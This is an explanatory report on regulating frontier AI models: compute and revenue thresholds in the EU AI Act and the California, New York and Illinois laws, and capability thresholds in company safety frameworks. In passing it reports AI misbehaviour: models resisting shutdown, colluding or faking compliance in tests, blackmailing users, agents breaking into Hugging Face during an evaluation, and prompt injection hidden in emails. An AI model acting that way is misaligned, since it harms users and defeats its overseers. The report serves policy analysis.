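# Rules for training, deploying, documenting, auditing and securing potentially dangerous AI models

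## What makes an AI model potentially dangerous, and the rules first proposed for it

Rules for potentially dangerous AI models apply to frontier models, a small class of general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Some may be able to help a person cause mass harm, or may cause it themselves by acting against their developer's intentions. Company policies, statutes and voluntary agreements now cover the decision to train such a model, its release, what the developer must document, who checks the developer, and how well the developer secures the model. Two papers from 2023 addressed most of these subjects before the European Union or any American state had a law on frontier models.

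### How developers make and release a frontier model

A frontier model is a network of simple processing units joined by a very large number of connections, each with a strength called a weight. During training, software measures the model's errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, so no engineer sets the weights by hand. Because the model's abilities come from this process rather than a specification, the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model.

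The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in text that covers nearly the whole internet. In post-training, the developer changes how the model behaves by training it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Since OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning much more heavily to get models to work through a problem at length before they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reported that post-training once took about 1 percent of the training computation, and that industry observers put it at 10 to 20 percent by mid-2025.

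During training, the developer saves versions of the weights, called checkpoints. Training runs routinely fail partway and restart from a checkpoint. A developer can therefore halt a run without losing what it has trained so far, then resume or go back to an earlier version. Each checkpoint is also a model that someone could test or steal.

Staff often use a model for practical work before the public sees it, and some models may never go on sale. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that this internal use blurs the line between development and deployment. A developer can release a model as a hosted service, keeping the weights on computers it controls while customers send requests through a chatbot or a programming interface. It can then watch for misuse, close accounts, add safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can instead publish the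 weights for anyone to download. Open weights help researchers and smaller firms a good deal, but nobody can recall them, users can strip out their safeguards more easily, and people can run them where no one is monitoring.

Developers cannot always control who gets a model's weights. Anderljung and colleagues recount that in February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and that within a week users had posted them on several websites.

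### Extreme risk, dangerous capability and alignment

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) supplied most of the definitions that later policies adapted. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so people at the companies that such rules would bind helped draft them.

They define an extreme risk as a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage, or political disruption as serious as a war between states. Legislators have since set much lower thresholds. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers "catastrophic" risks, which MultiState (2025) summarises as incidents that injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. That dollar threshold is less than a hundredth of the 2023 figure.

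A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or if the model acted against its developer's intentions. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine candidates. Several are means of attack, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, manipulating people, or helping to build a weapon. Others would matter mostly in a model that evades human control, such as telling a test from real use, or copying itself to other computers and earning the money to keep running there. The list also includes long-term planning and skill at building AI systems, which customers pay for, so a developer can't simply leave out everything on the list. A model also doesn't need every capability required to cause harm, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system can supply what is missing.

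Alignment is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. An alignment test measures whether a model tends to pursue long-term goals that nobody gave it, seek power, resist shutdown or collude with other AI systems, whereas a capability test measures what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be harder to build than capability tests. A model may produce the sentence "I do not object to being shut down" in a test and still try to prevent a shutdown when it has a real opportunity.

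They used these terms to set a rule of thumb that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. At this stage, the developer can't argue that the users are honest or that the model has behaved well so far. Those arguments become relevant later, when the developer wants to release the model and has to show very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. The rule is deliberately cautious and will class as highly dangerous some models that would never have hurt anyone.

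### From the first training decision to the review after release

Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to inform responsible training, responsible deployment, transparency and appropriate security. Under their plan, a developer would test weaker models, from earlier runs or small experiments, before the training run and use the results to try to forecast what the larger model will be able to do. That forecast would go into a training risk assessment. During the run, researchers would repeat the tests at regular intervals.

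If the results are worrying enough, the developer delays or pauses the training run. It then looks for the cause and changes the data or the training method, or settles for a smaller model. The change has to fix the underlying problem, because a test stops being a useful warning once developers train models to pass it. Developers should prepare for delays by having other work ready for the idle chips and by not promising customers or investors a release date. In a mature system, an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve a risky run.

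Before releasing a model, the developer carries out a deployment risk assessment to decide whether to release it at all and with which safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that standards or regulation could set a minimum period for testing, including how long outsiders have access to the model. The developer would then widen access gradually as evidence of safe behaviour builds up. They covered internal use in a single sentence, suggesting that a coding assistant for the developer's own engineers might also need testing first, since a capable one could insert subtle vulnerabilities into the code.

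After release, the developer monitors how people use the model, designs new tests based on what it observes, and tests updates that could raise the risk. A large update goes through the whole procedure again. The developer can restrict or end the deployment at any point, and if it turns out that the developer could have recognised a release as unsafe, an external audit of the decision could follow. This part of the plan assumes that the developer hosts the model. A developer that has published the weights can keep testing the model but can no longer withdraw it.

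The plan also covers transparency and security. Developers would report worrying results to other developers or to regulators, share risk assessments before release so that others can criticise them, publish findings for other scientists, and demonstrate dangerous behaviour to policymakers. The security measures are meant to guard against insiders, outsiders and the model itself. They include tight limits on the model's network access, a way to shut down its actions quickly, and a requirement that two people authorise any change to the systems on which it runs. Nearly every step depends on model evaluations, which, as Shevlane and colleagues accepted, cannot detect every risk.

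### Three problems and the rules that answer them

Shevlane and colleagues described what a careful developer would do. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued that governments would have to make sure developers did these things, citing three features of frontier models.

They called one of these the unexpected capabilities problem. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills can appear suddenly, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers dispute that these jumps are real. The problem would remain without them, because no one can test a general-purpose model on every task, and users keep finding abilities that the developer missed. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it markedly better at some problems. The rules proposed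 for this problem are risk assessments before release, repeated when new information comes in, and reporting duties that let regulators see what is under development.

The deployment safety problem is that safeguards are imperfect. Users find prompts that get round a model's refusals, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant later reads and obeys. Whether a use is harmful also often depends on context that the developer never sees, since the same copywriting skill can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. To address this problem, Anderljung and colleagues proposed scrutiny by outside experts and a fixed protocol that ties the form of release to the assessed risk, from unrestricted release to no release. Monitoring after release would catch some of the risks that the protocol misses.

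Proliferation makes both problems worse. Training a frontier model is very expensive and running one costs far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. Capabilities spread through open release, theft and imitation. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. A Stanford group tried to recreate ChatGPT for under $600, although later research suggests that the copy fell short of the original. The remedy for proliferation is to secure models against theft and to withhold open release of the most capable ones until developers can show that it is safe. Proliferation is also the main reason Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for *developing* a model as well as for deploying it, because a thief can take the weights before any release. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that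 hasty regulation could lock in bad rules and entrench the largest companies.

### Why the rules attach to the model and not only to its use

Legislators could regulate how people use AI models, for example in hiring, lending or medicine, rather than the models themselves. *AI safety is not a model property*, published by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, supplied much of the argument for this approach. Its main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link, and the malicious part is the linked web page, which the model never sees. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about biological weapons, because most of what a would-be attacker needs to ask is general synthetic biology and the hard part is the laboratory work. They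 argued that defences belong mainly where attacks arrive, as email scanners do. They allowed a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, and limited their claim mostly to misuse.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers, too, traditionally assess a system in its setting (a self-driving car on given roads, in given weather), while work on frontier models looks at properties that hold across settings. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that to certify a model in advance, a regulator would have to foresee every tool it might use, including tools that do not exist yet.

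The phishing example is convincing, but it is less clear that it carries over to extreme harm. The biological example has weakened since 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though it remains uncertain how far material barriers still hold attackers back. Rules on use also bind only people whom regulators can reach. Anderljung and colleagues observed that a hospital or a bank will comply but a criminal group or a hostile state will not.

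The case for regulating use alone seems weakest for misalignment. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a tendency to deceive would arise during training, that users could rarely detect it, and that the user might be the victim, as when a model blackmails the person it works for. Sometimes no customer is involved. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation that July.

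Rules on use are not necessarily the lighter burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan concluded that HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules on use may also reduce safety. Researchers writing in Fast Company Middle East built a game-theoretic model of a developer and a firm that adapts its product, and found that a weak safety requirement on the adapting firm alone can leave the product less safe than no requirement would. The result concerns incentives in that model, and the researchers did not offer it as a measurement of any existing law.

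Cullen O'Keefe, who had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He argued that some safeguards work best on the model and others on the system around it or the setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted experts to keep probing models for dangerous abilities, to give defenders early warning. The remaining dispute is whether a bad result should ever be a reason to withhold the model.

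Their objection is stronger now in one respect, because a model's abilities depend more and more on what people add to it after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a small open-weight model that matched a much stronger reasoning model by using extra computation when it ran. They also cite Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that found a previously unknown software vulnerability after engineers connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. Testing the model alone would not have shown either result. Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, conclude that rules on models remain necessary but that systems, companies and cloud providers need rules too.

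### The instruments

Three American states and the European Union have statutes on the most capable models, according to the Center for Data Innovation. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The New York law takes effect in 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say California's approach trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the power to check. They see its influence in New York and Illinois.

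The only federal measure so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, its signatories promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee.

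| Instrument | Issuer | In force | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Individual developers | Since 2023, at different dates | No, unless a law requires one |
| EU AI Act | European Union | August 1, 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Code of Practice under the EU AI Act | European Commission | Published July 10, 2025 | No; signing is one way to show compliance with the Act |
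| SB 53 | California | January 1, 2026 | Yes |
| RAISE Act | New York | January 1, 2027 | Yes, from that date |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Enacted in 2026 | Yes, once in force |
| White House Accord | US President and six AI companies | Signed September 29, 2026 | No |

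## Which developers and models the rules cover

The statutes bind only some developers. Legislators can select them by the amount of computation used to train a model, the size of the company (its revenue or research spending), or what the model can do in tests. The American state laws combine computation with company size, while the EU AI Act combines computation with capability.

### The lines in the laws and in Anthropic's proposal

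Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass this threshold, and can argue in the notice that the model isn't that capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*. Models start to count as general-purpose at roughly 10^23 operations, with lighter duties.

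California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a big company can't avoid these duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales.

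New York and Illinois copied both figures in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text cited here predates final passage, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same computation threshold for the Act. The 10^26 figure comes from an earlier federal measure, Executive Order 14110, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

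Anthropic proposed a federal version in June 2026 and later sent members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. California's similar revenue threshold counts a company's revenue from all sources, not only AI.

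| Instrument | Training computation | Size of developer | Role of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | No test | The Commission can designate a model below the line; a developer can contest the presumption above it |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million gross revenue, for the heavier duties | None in the definition |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million gross revenue, for the heavier duties | None in the definition |
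| SB 315 (Illinois) | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million gross revenue, for the heavier duties | None in the definition |
| Anthropic's proposal | "Very large models" | Over $500 million revenue from AI, or over $1 billion AI research spending | None described by Baker Botts |

### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A parameter is usually one of the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Passing a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many large models use only part of the network for each token, so the estimate counts only the active parameters.

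A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens comes out at:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

The training run passes the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the way through, and finishes 4 percent below the American threshold. If the developer then adds 10 percent for reinforcement learning, the total reaches about 1.06 × 10^26. The state laws expressly count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so the model qualifies as a frontier model in all three states. A few years ago, when post-training took about 1 percent of the computation, the same model would have totaled 9.7 × 10^25, below the American threshold.

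When a model is this close to the threshold, the way its computation is counted can determine whether the rules cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation used to generate training data with an older model, or count repeated work twice when a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint. Suppose generating the data for the model above took 5 × 10^24 operations. Including them would put the model over 10^26 before any reinforcement learning, but the state definitions don't mention them. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in New York but not in Illinois. A developer near the threshold also has a reason to choose a counting method that keeps its model below it.

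### The case for computation as a first filter

Heim and Koessler made the main case for this threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They treat training compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, with other tools, including capability tests, used to decide what should happen to them. Compute suits this role because it correlates with capability and is easier to measure than other inputs to a model. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

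*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says that large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators can track. While pretraining drove most of the progress, researchers could also roughly predict a model's capabilities from the size of its training run. Such predictions depend on how developers make progress, and developers have since changed their methods.

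California's procedure for revising its definitions favours this kind of cutoff. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how complicated it is to determine who is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability test does badly on all three criteria, and research spending is hard for outsiders to verify. Singer, Bateman and colleagues still list which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in implementing SB 53.

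### The case against it

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker's view that the relationship between computation and danger is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are therefore likely to fail. It also describes several ways a model can become more capable, or stay as capable, with little training computation. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for any given ability. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, and fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pretraining.

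Ball and Ramakrishnan think OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Yet o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and a few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both. They add that no research identifies 10^26 operations as a dangerous amount. The bill's supporters chose it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

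A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a larger increase each year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful exceed 10^26 now and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the later models will be well behind the frontier, and small regulators will have to deal with all of them.

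Defenders of computation thresholds accept much of this criticism. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls it reasonable and proposes closing the loopholes, arguing that nothing else identifies potentially dangerous models so easily in advance. That reply works if the threshold only determines who has to test and report, but Hooker's objection would be very hard to answer if crossing it led directly to a ban.

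### The case for regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company rather than the model. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The firms at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, so a legislature would need to revise a company-based threshold less often. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups.

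More fundamentally, they argue that some of the danger doesn't come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable training method badly and lose it to a foreign state, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of models together, each too small for the rules to cover on its own. They compare AI companies with banks, where a process failure can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

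They also explain why a law shouldn't use tested capability to decide who is covered. Researchers still disagree about how to measure the dangerous properties, which may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. If a bad test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test. This seems right to me about legal scope, but it isn't an argument against using capability tests on developers who are already covered.

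Rules that target firms instead of models also have definitional problems. The sample clause refers to research aimed at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and lawyers could dispute that phrase just as engineers could dispute how to treat restarted training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed design, in which a model's properties trigger duties that cover the whole company. SB 53, which the governor signed nearly three months after their paper came out, is close to this design. A company that trains a large model falls under the law and must then address its internal governance and security as well as the model.

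### Hard cases

Distillation means training a small model on a large model's outputs, so that it acquires much of the same skill cheaply. The state laws count the computation used in the original training run and in later changes to "a preceding foundation model". A distilled model is usually a new network, so the large model's computation probably doesn't count towards it. If one company made both models, it stays covered because of the large one, but the small one isn't a frontier model and its release doesn't trigger a report. If another company distilled the small model, the laws may not cover that company at all.

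Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a clause in a 2025 version of the Act that covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. The final Act doesn't contain the clause because the state adopted California's definitions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the EU, smaller variants of a general-purpose model remain general-purpose models, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains, so the lighter duties apply to them. The Commission might have to designate a small model before the stricter duties apply.

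**Capability from more computation at the time of use.** None of these laws counts the computation a model uses when it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that someone could take a model below the threshold and make it as powerful as one above it by running it for longer. But a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual computation might not make good use of most of it. Adding this computation to the legal count would be awkward, because the same model would then be covered when one customer used it and not when another did. A rule that applies to the whole firm covers the developer's own heavy use but not a customer's. A capability test works here only if the testers use as much computation as a determined user would.

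In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 9.6 × 10^25 model above, the threshold is 3.2 × 10^25 operations. Typical fine-tuning would use less than 10^24, so someone could remove an open model's safeguards while staying far below the threshold. If the modifier of a systemic-risk model can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

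The American definitions leave another gap, because California and New York count a developer as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the required computation. Suppose one company publishes the 9.6 × 10^25-operation model, and another downloads it and adds reinforcement learning that takes 10 percent as much computation. The finished model has taken more than 10^26 operations, but neither company has used that many, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer. The New York law also does not cover companies that only host a model or build applications on it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

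The rules differ in how they cover a model that is never released. SB 53 applies as soon as a developer starts training, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's development, storage and internal use. New York's law covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a model kept in-house elsewhere could fall outside it. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. However, the European Commission treats a model as on the market once a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Act might still not cover a model that only helps its developer do AI research, a use where misalignment could matter a great deal.

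A retailer with $50 billion in sales and a small in-house chatbot is outside the state laws because it hasn't trained a frontier model. If it used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train an inefficient model, it would become a large frontier developer under those laws, even if the model performed poorly. In the EU, it could rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Under Anthropic's proposal, it would probably be exempt unless it earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion on AI research.

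A start-up can raise billions from investors while having almost no revenue. If it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the state laws give it only the lighter duties, which include a basic report on each release but no safety framework. Anthropic's research-spending test would cover it, as would Ball and Ramakrishnan's. If more efficient methods let the start-up build a dangerous model with little computation and money, every threshold based on either would miss it, and only a capability test would cover it. California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

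### What cheaper training and open models do to each line

Better algorithms make that last case more likely. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year (an illustrative rate), an ability that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would need only enough to meet the American threshold in two years, and the EU threshold about three years after that. Meanwhile, the largest developers keep training bigger models, so more models exceed both thresholds.

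These trends call for opposite corrections. If the purpose is to watch the newest and most capable models, legislators should raise the threshold as the frontier moves. If it is to catch every model that could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon, they should lower the threshold as that ability gets cheaper to develop, and accept that it will cover many more developers. The EU and California have both mostly chosen to track the frontier. The EU compares a model with the most advanced ones, and California's yearly review is meant to keep its definition at the frontier. However, Recital 111 of the EU Act calls for adjusting the threshold to algorithmic improvements and supplementing it with capability benchmarks. The Commission can itself change the threshold, while California's department can only recommend a change to the legislature.

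Rules that cover developers based on revenue or research spending work better at the frontier, where training still costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They do not cover a small company that cheaply matches last year's frontier models. If that company publishes the weights, people anywhere can run and modify the model, whatever their own revenue or research spending. The shorter the lag between closed and open models, the sooner similar abilities become available outside the rules on large developers.

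Tested capability stays meaningful as a criterion when training gets cheaper, because it measures what a model can do. The difficulty is finding the models to test, and testing open models before their weights are released. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold is the only one of these mechanisms that could cover a strong model trained cheaply by an obscure developer. But someone has to notice the model first, and if its weights are already public, designation may come too late to withdraw it.

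## What counts as a sign of danger

The amount of computation used to train a model can bring its developer under the law, but it is a poor guide to whether the model could help someone build a weapon. To judge that, developers use capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stated safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' safety frameworks and found such thresholds in nine. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish the thresholds they use. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

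### Ability, risk and early warning

A risk threshold is the highest probability people will tolerate for a given amount of harm. For example, it might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people.

An invented example shows how this differs from a capability threshold. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, which gives an expected 0.02 attacks a year. A model that doubles each group's chance adds 0.02, or one extra attack every 50 years. If safeguards keep 95 percent of the groups from getting useful help, the model adds only 0.001, or one extra attack every 1,000 years. The model is equally capable in both cases, but it would meet a limit of one extra attack per century only with the safeguards. Even with them, it would exceed a limit of one per 10,000 years.

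Nobody has reliable figures for the number of such groups or their odds, which is a practical reason to base thresholds on capability instead. Companies mostly describe tolerable risk in words rather than probabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but doesn't specify a tolerable probability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an "acceptable level" of risk and states that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

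An early-warning level is set below the danger point to give the developer time to respond. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that might reach a dangerous level before their next full assessment. When a model passes one, staff study how close it is to the dangerous level and draw up a response. If they judge that the model is still far from that level, they can move the alert threshold. In April 2026 the company also added "tracked capability levels" for abilities that pose significant but less extreme risks. These levels have their own safeguards, so they serve as lower danger levels as well as early warnings of the higher ones.

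Capability thresholds are part of conditional rules of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". Anthropic (2026) explained that it chose this form in 2023 to deal with risks that did not exist yet but could emerge quickly. For instance, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company would have to add stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. It activated these protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025. Under a conditional rule, a developer doesn't have to apply heavy safeguards to weaker models, and it commits to the rule before it has a finished product to sell.

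Safeguards can be required at different stages. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High level needs security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before deployment. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI had not specified the safeguards for the Critical level when it published the framework, which calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI specifies them.

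### The thresholds in company policies

OpenAI labels abilities High if they significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and Critical if they open up new ones. Version 2 of its framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of its approach. In August, the company repeated the Critical wording for cybersecurity unchanged. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, plus one for automated research and one for misaligned systems in sensitive positions.

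| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a threat without human intervention | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them. CB-2: replaces a world-leading specialist in developing new ones | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" (September 2025 wording) |
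| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: breaks into many well-defended critical systems without human intervention | No separate threshold | A critical level for help with attacks |
| AI research | High: equals a good assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automates the research | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Accelerates AI research to potentially destabilising levels |
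| Manipulation | None since April 2025 | None | Substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| Misaligned behaviour | Research categories without thresholds | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | A tracked level for stealth and awareness of its situation |

OpenAI's High level for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help that lets a novice do more than they could without the model. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and the baseline for Anthropic's CB-2 is the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline lets developers measure the total effect of many small improvements. If a developer compared each model only with its predecessor, those improvements could eventually enable novices to make a weapon without any single model crossing the threshold.

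For the Critical level, OpenAI gives the example of a threat comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A, whose agents spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. A model also qualifies if, connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a dangerous agent without human involvement. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and if the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

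In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it automates whole attacks against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from only a general goal. Words such as "reasonably" and "many" leave a lot to judgment.

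The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a particular concern about the cyber thresholds, because cybersecurity is the only category where a High rating triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would need only security controls. OpenAI partly covers this case elsewhere in the framework by planning to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with any High capability can also carry out long harmful tasks without human direction.

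The thresholds for AI research concern speed as well as skill. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a better research scientist than any human, or if, for several months running, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that this step originally took about 20 weeks.

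Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times their cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If computation and efficiency together normally improve 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace would make that 81-fold (9 × 9). A doubling is a lower bar than OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, though Anthropic measures overall progress and OpenAI measures the time between models.

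OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about whether manipulation belongs in their safety frameworks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying that it did not meet the definition of severe harm and largely needed a response from society. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to the old Critical level, which described content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act. Five months later, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's new critical level for harmful manipulation.

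### How a developer decides that a model has reached a threshold

OpenAI starts with automated tests. Staff run them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its strongest settings and the best supporting software, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the testers should also try fine-tuning the model. The biology tests cover the process from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold.

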